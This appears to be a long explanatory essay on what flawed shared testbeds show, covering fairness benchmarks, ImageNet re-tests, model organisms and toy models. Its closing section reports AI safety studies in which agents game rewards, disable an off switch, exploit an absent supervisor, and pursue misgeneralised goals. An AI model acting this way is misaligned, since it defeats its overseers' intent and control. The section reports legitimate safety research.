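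FairGround addressed a different question from Cruz and Hardt, who found a clear winner, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. In FairGround, Simson and colleagues applied post-processing to a logistic regression, whereas Cruz and Hardt applied it to the most accurate of 1,000 models. A method's rank also depends on whether the ranking rewards small gaps or accuracy. Cruz and Hardt found that Zemel's method, for example, could achieve very small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

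The claim that one sophisticated method generally beats another has not survived re-testing. Kamiran and Calders found on Adult that a method can shrink the gap it targets, and this modest result has held on many datasets, though not all. The best-supported way to equalize error rates on tabular data is to build the most accurate model available and adjust its cutoffs.

### When post-processing makes the gap worse

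Even this advice has exceptions. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's post-processing tool on data about criminal justice, incomes, law students, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and schools. For each combination of dataset and model, Narla compared the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates before and after the tool enforced statistical parity.

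The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points. The study includes two versions of one law-school dataset, and counting only one changes the first result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. In a group of seven, one changed prediction moves the group's rate by 14 percentage points. The next table shows the results when Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people in the test set.

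| Model on the COMPAS data | Gap before and after, all groups | Gap before and after, larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 points | 38.5 → 18.7 points |
| Random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 points | 20.2 → 16.3 points |
| Gradient boosting | 85.7 → 57.1 points | 36.1 → 20.0 points |

With this rule, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrank. The remaining exception was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on data from 395 school pupils. It had memorised its training data, so cutoffs chosen on those pupils did not suit new ones, and the gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the cutoffs on separate pupils, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7.

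The evidence that post-processing harms models that are already nearly fair is weaker. It comes from four cases in two loan datasets. The fairness gap grew in three of them, from 1.8 to 1.9 points, from 0.5 to 1.6, and from 0.9 to 3.1. A gap that starts near zero has little room to fall, so even random variation will tend to increase it.

In a more worrying case, the gap did close, but many more borrowers were predicted to default. On data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Post-processing brought the ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income group. The original model had predicted default for less than 4 percent of borrowers overall, while the true rate was 20 percent. Part of this increase occurred because the post-processing tool also gave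 equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and non-defaulters. A lender that looked only at the ratio would have missed that it was turning down far more poor borrowers than before.

### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

In one sense, the second claim needs no experiment, because the best model that meets an extra condition cannot be more accurate than the best model without that condition if both are tested on the same people and labels. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost.

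In early results, fairness constraints reduced performance only slightly on Adult, because of its high income threshold, but more in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates for Broward County.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied real projects in which an agency could help only a limited number of people. They found that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was negligible in practice across several policy areas, over time, and at different resource levels and protected group sizes. This agreed with their earlier work in Los Angeles on social services meant to keep people out of jail.

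An invented example shows how the loss can be so small. A city has places for 100 people and chooses those with the highest predicted need. To reach an equal share of the people in need in each group, it replaces 10 people near the cutoff with 10 from another group who have slightly lower scores. If the first 10 each have a 50 percent chance of needing help and their replacements have a 45 percent chance, the city will reach, on average, 0.5 fewer people who need help. The loss grows when the groups' risks are far apart, because the city must replace many people with others whose scores are much lower.

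Other re-tests found losses in predictive performance between these extremes. In Ding and colleagues' national data, reaching near-perfect statistical parity lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. In FairGround, many methods changed very little, but where they had a noticeable effect, better fairness often came with worse predictions. Narla found losses of at most 3.5 points on the COMPAS and census data. On the law-school data, two models lost about 15 points, while a third lost only 1 point for nearly the same reduction in the gap. These figures also include the effect of the tool changing what counts as a good prediction, so they overstate or understate the loss from fairness alone by an unknown amount.

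Chance complicates all of these measurements. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained many models on different random samples of the same data and measured how often the models agreed about each person, which they call self-consistency. If 90 of 100 models flag a defendant, two models picked at random agree about that person 82 percent of the time. If only 50 do, two models agree about half the time, so the decision depends on which sample the developer happened to use.

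Some people in the standard datasets were close to this second case. Cooper and colleagues considered the problem so common that it is "arguably unreasonable" to give fairness and accuracy figures much weight in practice. A reported drop of 1 or 2 points from a single training run may therefore be weak evidence about the method being tested. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, they propose combining many models and making no prediction when the models disagree too much. This improves the figures for the people who still get predictions, but someone has to decide about the others.

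Elzayn and Goldin measured several kinds of unfairness at once. They trained logistic regression with a penalty for score gaps between groups among people with the same outcome. As they increased the penalty, these gaps shrank, but among people with the same score, the groups differed more in how often they had the outcome. Accuracy also fell, so total unfairness rose. On the COMPAS data, penalising only the gap among people with a new arrest reversed the gap among people without one. On some other datasets, both gaps shrank.

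These experiments used only long-established datasets, so they did not test the pattern on new data. However, the accounting identity implies that such trade-offs are not limited to those datasets.

The second claim holds with conditions. Equalising a particular measure usually lowers accuracy, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to many points, depending on the measure, the groups and the task. Neither the small loss on Adult nor the larger one in Broward County reliably predicted the loss elsewhere.

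### Simple rules for predicting re-arrest

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions predicted reoffending correctly about 67 percent of the time on ProPublica's data. COMPAS, with its long questionnaire, was right about 65 percent of the time. People recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, did about as well.

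Elaine Angelino and colleagues produced a rule that fits in one sentence. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They too found that COMPAS was no more accurate than such simple models.

ProPublica's cutoff mistake makes these comparisons look more impressive than they are. In the uncorrected file, COMPAS is right 65.4 percent of the time, and a rule that predicts no new arrest for anybody is right 54.9 percent of the time. In Barenstein's corrected counts, the figures are 65.8 and 63.8 percent, so COMPAS's advantage falls from about 10 points to 2. Since a rule that treats everyone the same is nearly as accurate as COMPAS, equal accuracy is weak evidence that two tools are equally good.

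*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared complex "black-box" models with interpretable ones, which a person can read and check. Some of the interpretable models were tables of points that fit on one page. The comparison used a better measure, one that does not depend on a cutoff or on the base rate. Flores and colleagues had used the same measure to check how well COMPAS ranks defendants.

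Wang and colleagues used data from Broward County and from the state of Kentucky, where the records covered pretrial interviews from 2009 to 2018. They predicted six kinds of reoffending, including violent, drug and property crime, over six months and over two years. In Broward County, 45.5 percent of the 1,954 people in the study had a new charge within two years. In Kentucky, the figure was 20.4 percent, but it counted only charges that led to a conviction.

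The black-box models did not do significantly better than the interpretable ones on any of these 12 tasks. Several interpretable models also beat COMPAS in Broward County and the Public Safety Assessment, an existing free and public scoring system, in both places. The foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment partly funded the study, so this result went against a funder's product. However, one of the researchers, Cynthia Rudin, is a leading advocate of interpretable models.

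Models trained in Broward County or Kentucky performed worse when applied to the other, and Ding and colleagues found a similar problem with income models in different states. Wang and colleagues concluded that each place should train its own model and update it over time. Part of the difference between the two places may come from how Wang and colleagues compiled the data, since they counted all charges in one place and only convictions in the other.

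The Kentucky data had no COMPAS scores, so researchers could not test there whether simple rules match COMPAS. Some of the interpretable models they tested are also more elaborate than a rule based on age and earlier convictions. The broader claim that complexity adds little to predictions of re-arrest held in both Kentucky and Broward County. Zeng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from records of people released from prison, so the claim does not depend on ProPublica's data.

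Dressel and Farid's finding about untrained people held up less well. In 2020 Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Without this feedback, which judges rarely get, algorithms did better than people. In tests on three datasets, the algorithms' lead was especially large when they had more information about each person.

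## When flawed shared testbeds gave lasting results in other fields

Rankings of bias-reduction methods on Adult and the COMPAS data mostly changed when researchers moved to other data. Image recognition researchers also competed for years on a few flawed datasets, but their rankings of methods have largely held up on other data. In biology, some findings from laboratory animals have held up elsewhere and others have not.

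### Two rebuilt image benchmarks

In the 2010s, researchers tested most new image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an estimate that about 20 percent of ImageNet's pictures could reasonably have several labels, but each has only one. To compensate, the ImageNet competition accepted an answer if any of five guesses matched the label. For a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer", the answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore counted as correct.

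Overuse was a more serious worry. A test set measures how well a model handles new pictures only if nobody has tuned the model to that set. Thousands of teams had tuned their models against the same public test sets, so some of the reported progress might not have carried over to new pictures.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets in the same way as the originals. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photos uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results.

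| Model | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, new test set | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, older method without deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress. The ranking of the models by accuracy hardly changed.

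The better models lost less accuracy on the new test sets. Each additional point on the original ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. If overuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, although they could not rule out that overuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

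They also made two other versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool, using photos on which more crowd workers agreed. Average accuracy was 12 points lower on the main version than on the original test set, and 2 points higher on the version with the most agreement. The choice of photos moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the range among the neural networks more accurate than AlexNet.

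### A deliberately different dataset

The new test sets had the same classes and sources as the old ones, and the models had learned from the original training pictures. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) removed these similarities by using a new dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes unrelated to ImageNet's, such as "cleats" and "batter". An automatic procedure chose the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, so many more are wrong than in ImageNet.

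Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new data. They knew what ranking to expect, so they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance to avoid adjusting the models until they got that ranking.

The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance only once in 362,880 times. Accuracy on the noisy web pictures was much lower, at about 40 percent for AlexNet and 60 percent for the best design, compared with 57 and 85 percent on ImageNet. But on both datasets, the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet. A researcher using only the noisy web pictures would probably have chosen the same designs.

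This stability has limits. The nine designs were milestones, and some were far apart in accuracy. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on CIFAR-10, most of the best models were too close in accuracy to rank reliably. They also cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some small, older datasets. *LOVM* (2023) reports that ranking vision models by their ImageNet scores misses changes in order between datasets.

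Label errors also matter more as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a new, more careful set. The two were closely related among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Rough labels can show that one model is far better than another, but they are less useful for comparing models that are about as accurate as the labels.

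### Why the rankings lasted

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ImageNot co-author Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks contribute to science mainly through rankings rather than accuracy figures. He accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks but thinks their success still needs a scientific explanation.

Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why heavy reuse of the test set did so little harm. One is that researchers mostly build on a result only if it beats the previous best, so they learn little about the test pictures from each round of testing. The other is that researchers train their models in similar ways on the same data, so the models they test vary much less than all possible models, and few happen to suit those pictures. The experiments did not support one explanation over the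 other.

Neither reason guarantees that rankings will last elsewhere. Hardt argues that rankings are less stable for language models, partly because developers train on different and often undisclosed data. A weaker model may score higher because its training data contained more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific examples before comparing scores.

On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding new models can also reverse the order of two models that have not changed. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A comes first on the first two tasks and second on the third, and model B takes the other places, so A leads. Then two weaker models are added. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, so B leads.

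Comparisons of bias-reduction methods lack some of the conditions that helped ImageNet. These methods often have tiny effects, while the best ImageNet model beat AlexNet by 28 points. Researchers also judge the methods on both fairness and accuracy, and on the Portuguese bank data, fairness rankings were much less stable than performance rankings.

### The cost of concentrating on a few datasets

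*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how heavily machine learning relies on a few datasets. Using a public catalogue of papers, the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient for each of 133 research areas, such as face recognition. The coefficient is 0 if an area's papers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. By 2020, the median was 0.60. An area with four datasets would have this value if researchers used one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each.

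Dataset use became concentrated on fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, though less clearly in research on language. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Many research areas also used datasets made for other tasks. Only about 7 percent of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose.

Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy. Researchers have to work with a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and large datasets are expensive to make. But they warn that too much concentration can distort the measurement of progress and let a few wealthy institutions influence what everyone studies.

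ImageNet shows that heavy use does not necessarily make a dataset's rankings unreliable. However, ImageNot, the test on a deliberately different dataset, came twelve years after AlexNet, and until then nobody could be sure how far the rankings extended. It also addresses only part of the concern about concentration, because although the same designs would have won on different pictures, researchers might have learned more by working on a different problem. In fairness research, no improvement in the rankings on Adult could have revealed anything about religious discrimination, because Adult does not record religion.

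### Laboratory animals

Biologists also share convenient material that differs from what they want to understand. Laboratories exchange standard strains of fruit flies, mice and the tiny worm *C. elegans*, which are cheap to keep and breed quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms*, Ankeny and Leonelli's *What's so special about model organisms?* (2011) distinguishes such species from other experimental animals partly by their broad representational scope, meaning that results extend to many other species. A model organism also needs a clear representational target, the phenomenon it stands in for. A worm might be a good model of how cells die but a poor one of how people recover from surgery.

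Research on cell death in *C. elegans* carried over to humans. During the worm's development, 131 of its 1,090 cells die on a fixed schedule. In the 1980s and early 1990s, H. Robert Horvitz and colleagues identified genes that cause these deaths and one that prevents them. Researchers then found related genes in humans. In 1992 David Vaux and colleagues put a human gene, BCL2, into worms, and it prevented some of the deaths. This was direct evidence that the two species share part of the mechanism. Venetoclax, a leukaemia drug that US regulators approved in 2016, kills cancer cells by blocking the protein made from BCL2.

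The mechanism of cell death found in the worm carried over to humans, but nobody expects 12 percent of human cells to die during development, as happens in the worm.

Many drugs meant to protect the brain after a stroke reduced brain damage in animals, but large human trials mostly found no benefit. In 2006 Victoria O'Collins and colleagues counted 1,026 experimental stroke treatments, 114 of which doctors had tried in people. One of the most promising protective drugs, NXY-059, failed in a trial of more than 3,000 patients published in 2007. Drugs that dissolve blood clots, however, help both animals and people.

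The animals in these experiments were typically young and healthy and often received the drug soon after the stroke, whereas patients tend to be old, often have other illnesses, and may reach hospital hours later. Many experiments also failed to assign animals to treatments at random or to hide the treatment from the person measuring the damage. Repeating an experiment in another laboratory did little good if the new experiment had the same faults.

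*Model Organisms* (Ankeny and Leonelli 2020) treats these species as part of a distinctive way of doing research. A reviewer in the *BJPS Review of Books* objects that the book does not explain how the artificiality of laboratory organisms affects what they can show about the real world. Uniform animals make experiments easier to compare, as a shared dataset does. But the reviewer argues that if the results apply only to organisms that vary little, they are much less useful for medicine, because people and their surroundings vary a great deal. The stroke research supports this objection. The objection applies less to cell death, which depends on machinery that worms and humans inherited from a common ancestor.

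### What a toy model can show

A toy model is a simple description of a process, often with invented people or numbers. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two groups of people scattered over a grid. Each person is content to live in a minority but moves if too few neighbours belong to the same group. The grid often ends up sharply segregated, even though nobody wanted that. The model shows that mild preferences can produce segregation, but not that they caused it in Chicago, where discriminatory lending and housing rules also played a part, or how many cities became segregated this way.

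Philosophers call this a "how-possibly" explanation, as opposed to a "how-actually" one. In 2018 Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann argued that a toy model can provide a how-actually explanation if it is a simplified application of a well-confirmed theory, such as Newton's mechanics. A model without such backing provides only a how-possibly explanation.

Recht and colleagues used a toy model to show how accuracy could fall while the ranking stayed the same. Each picture has a difficulty and each model has a skill, s. The chance that a model classifies a picture correctly depends only on the skill minus the difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

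Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The next table uses invented skills of 1 and 1.5, with σ = 0.75, and makes the new pictures harder by raising μ from 0 to 0.5.

| | Original pictures | Harder pictures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 78.8% | 65.5% | 13.3 points |
| Stronger model | 88.5% | 78.8% | 9.7 points |

Both models do worse, their ranking stays the same, and the stronger model's performance drops less, as in the real experiment. Recht and colleagues stress that they do not mean this as the true explanation.

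Researchers can learn more from a toy model through robustness analysis, which means changing the model's assumptions to see whether its result still holds. The biologist Richard Levins described the idea in 1966 with the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In the philosopher Michael Weisberg's more detailed 2006 account, researchers look for a result that several models share, identify the structure those models have in common, and work out when that structure produces the result.

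The picture model passes part of this test, since Recht and colleagues note that other simple formulas for the chance of success also produce a linear relationship. But those formulas still give each model a single level of skill. Suppose instead that model X classifies 90 percent of animals and 70 percent of vehicles correctly, while model Y gets 80 and 85 percent. X scores higher on a test set of 80 percent animals and 20 percent vehicles, by 86 to 81 percent, but Y scores higher when those proportions are reversed, by 84 to 74 percent. The stable ranking therefore depends on assuming a single level of skill, and only experiments can show how often that assumption approximately holds for real models.

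Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued against Levins in 1993 that agreement between models proves little if all of them are wrong in the same way. Many of the stroke experiments likewise agreed with one another but shared the same faults.

### Four tests for a result from a flawed testbed

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any result from a flawed testbed:

1. Does the argument use the data at all?
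2. Does it claim that something can happen, or how often it happens?
3. Is the result a ranking or a magnitude?
4. Has anyone repeated it where the known defect is absent?

Errors in the data cannot affect an argument that does not use the data, such as Chouldechova's identity. But applying the identity to Broward County requires evidence that base rates differ there, and that evidence consists of arrest records. A correct proof can also be unimportant, and a popular dataset may lead researchers to prove theorems about the wrong problem.

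One sound example is enough to show that something can happen. Kamiran and Calders' test on Adult disproved the claim that deleting the sex column always removes the gap in predictions between men and women, but it could not show how often deletion fails. Because almost anything can happen in some dataset, such a result is most informative when it contradicts something people believed. The example must also be real. Nearly all of the last defendants in ProPublica's file were re-arrested, but the reporters' selection rule produced that pattern.

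In image recognition, the rankings of models held up even though the magnitudes of their scores did not. A ranking deserves more trust if the differences between models are large and the models were equally prepared, and less if developers are trying to win. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models benchmarking as a game in which developers of unknown quality can raise their scores by training for the test.

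Some decisions also need magnitudes. A court has to know how many people a policy would detain, and it cannot learn that from a ranking of tools. But magnitudes are hard to interpret. The Fragile Families Challenge was a 2017 competition to predict how American teenagers' lives were going. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that these low scores would show that life outcomes are unpredictable only if researchers could rule out other causes, such as too few families or missing information.

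The most direct check is to repeat a result without the known defect, which can support the result or undermine it. Barenstein's correction left the gap in false positive rates intact but lowered the re-arrest rates. But new data bring new defects and may keep old ones that nobody has noticed. Wang and colleagues' Kentucky records avoid ProPublica's cutoff mistake, but they include only charges that led to a conviction and still omit offences that police never detected.

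## What small test environments in AI safety have shown since 2016

AI safety researchers also share small test settings, but they usually put the flaw in on purpose. The designer of a toy environment builds an artificial setting that allows one particular safety problem to occur, and knows exactly where the problem is.

Many of these settings use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling and hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers soon built simpler settings to study such failures.

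### Gridworlds: a visible reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents puzzles on boards of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right for up to 100 steps. By default it loses 1 point per step, and in several puzzles it gains 50 points for reaching a goal.

Each puzzle scores the agent with two functions. The reward function, R, produces the points the agent receives. The performance function, R*, measures what the designers want, and the agent never sees it. If the two functions differ, Leike and colleagues call the puzzle a specification problem, because the reward leaves out something that matters. If they are the same, the puzzle is a robustness problem, in which something else makes the reward hard to collect, such as a change in the layout after training.

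The boat race is a specification problem based on CoastRunners. The track is a ring of eight cells, and the middle cell on each side has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell moving clockwise, and it loses the usual 1 point per step. The hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus anticlockwise moves.

| | Driving laps | Stepping on and off one arrow |
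|---|---|---|
| Steps in one cycle | 8 | 2 |
| Reward for one cycle | 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Reward over 100 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Laps completed | 12.5 | 0 |

Both behaviours earn the same reward, so the training signal gives the agent no reason to race.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each puzzle. In the boat race, both went back and forth instead of completing laps. In another puzzle, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but both algorithms learned to put a bucket over the agent's head that makes every plant look watered.

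The researchers wrote that they expected these failures, because neither algorithm could take the hidden score into account. The experiments therefore showed that the failures can happen in a working system, but not how often they happen elsewhere. The results also depended on the algorithm. A2C learned to disable an off switch, while Rainbow ignored it, as earlier theory had predicted. Rainbow drank a flask of whisky that made its later moves mostly random, but a version with a different learning rule avoided it.

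### The same puzzles with language models

Almost nine years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the puzzles into text and gave them to language models. It first tested four large models without training them on the puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles.

Training produced the same failure in the boat race. These runs lasted 50 steps, so the maximum reward was about 25. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 but had a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the puzzle, drove laps and earned a similar reward of 24, but its hidden score was 48 out of 50.

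Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, meaning that the models settle on the first strategy that earns a reward. They tried more precise feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for randomness, but none of these solved the problem. But better exploration would not be enough in the boat race, because an agent that discovers how to complete laps gets no more reward than one that steps back and forth.

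In the absent supervisor puzzle, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and only then does crossing subtract 30 points from the reward. The hidden score subtracts 30 for every crossing. An agent that always crosses loses an average of 15 points of reward and 30 points of hidden score. An agent that crosses only when the supervisor is away loses almost no reward and an average of 15 points of hidden score. The gap between reward and hidden score is about 15 points for both agents, so it does not distinguish an agent that ignores the supervisor from one that takes advantage of the supervisor's absence.

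The levels of the two scores are more informative. GPT-5-mini, without training, averaged 28 points of reward and a hidden score of 13, and it took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. The trained 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Its reward was close to the maximum, which suggests it had learned to avoid the tile only under supervision. The puzzle was designed to detect this behaviour, although the training run stopped before the results had fully settled.

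The results for untrained models are harder to interpret because the prompts did not describe the task. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Much of its poor performance therefore came from not being given the goal. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did very well on the off-switch puzzle, but only because it misidentified the tile that shuts it down as an object to collect.

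The distinction between the visible reward and the hidden score is still useful for much larger systems, and so is the category of reward gaming, now usually called reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao note that the evaluation organisation METR found reward hacking in leading models in 2025. For their training experiments, they also kept the puzzles about absent supervisors, safe exploration and changed layouts. The large models nearly solved the whisky puzzle without training. The 2017 scores were poor predictors of how language models would perform. Both original algorithms failed badly when the layout changed, averaging −72.5 and −78.5, but the trained language models did well on that puzzle.

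### CoinRun: a capable agent with the wrong goal

An agent can also fail when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

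During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For testing, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent's skills carry over to a new situation, but it pursues something other than the intended goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly. Their formal definition has two conditions for a path τ that the agent takes in the new situation: it earns little reward, and

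p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The researchers compared how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of more than 99.9 percent that an agent heading for the old location of its goal was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had only memorised its route and got lost, the probability was 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they judged the agent's goal from its behaviour.

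The researchers also investigated what the agent had learned. Its network had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall and hardly changed when the coin was missing. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so saying it had a single wrong goal is a simplification.

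### How much variety the agent needed

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variety reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

These amounts do not apply to every game. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. They gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. CoinRun therefore shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible and that variety in training can reduce it, but not how much variety another system would need.

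Later attempts to prevent goal misgeneralisation still used small games. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no information about reward there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used mazes to study training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. It also checked that low-scoring agents were still good at pursuing the substitute goal, to avoid mistaking incompetence for goal misgeneralisation.

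### A similar failure in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case much like CoinRun. During training, the correct answer to every multiple-choice question was option A. The training signal was accurate, but the model learned to pick option A instead of the right answer, and this carried over to kinds of questions not seen in training. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which the answer to every example question in the prompt was A. Models then wrote arguments for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 percent.

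These results confirm that a language model can learn a substitute that happens to match the right answer during training. Whether the substitute counts as a goal is less clear. The CoinRun agent had to jump over obstacles to reach the end of the level, but choosing A takes no skill. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a fixed rule explains that choice at least as well as a goal does. The models that wrote persuasive arguments for A fit the definition better, because they used their abilities to support the wrong answer.

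Researchers have also applied the idea of goal misgeneralisation more loosely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists it alongside emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in many other areas. Both involve unintended generalisation, but the CoinRun results do not explain why emergent misalignment happens or predict how strong it will be.

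### A small network that stores more features than it has dimensions

The third setting has no agent and concerns how neural networks store information. This matters for safety because researchers want to inspect a network and find out what it represents. A single neuron, or unit in a network, often responds to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, and the dimensions are the numbers available to represent features.

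*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in a network small enough to understand completely.

1. Each artificial example, x, is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Features are called sparse when S is high.
2. The network compresses the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, by calculating h = Wx.
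3. It tries to recover the features by calculating x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.
4. Training adjusts W and b to reduce Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

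The smallest version, with two equally important features and one dimension, can be worked out by hand. The network can store both features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and both outputs are right. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and both outputs are wrong. Storing the features this way therefore causes errors only when both are present.

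The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the average of the other. If p is the chance that each feature is present, the average squared error is p²/3 for storing both and p/3 − p²/4 for storing one.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error when storing one | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

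The better choice switches when p is 4/7, or about 57 percent. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches in trained networks and compared them to phase changes in physics. Without the ReLU step, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

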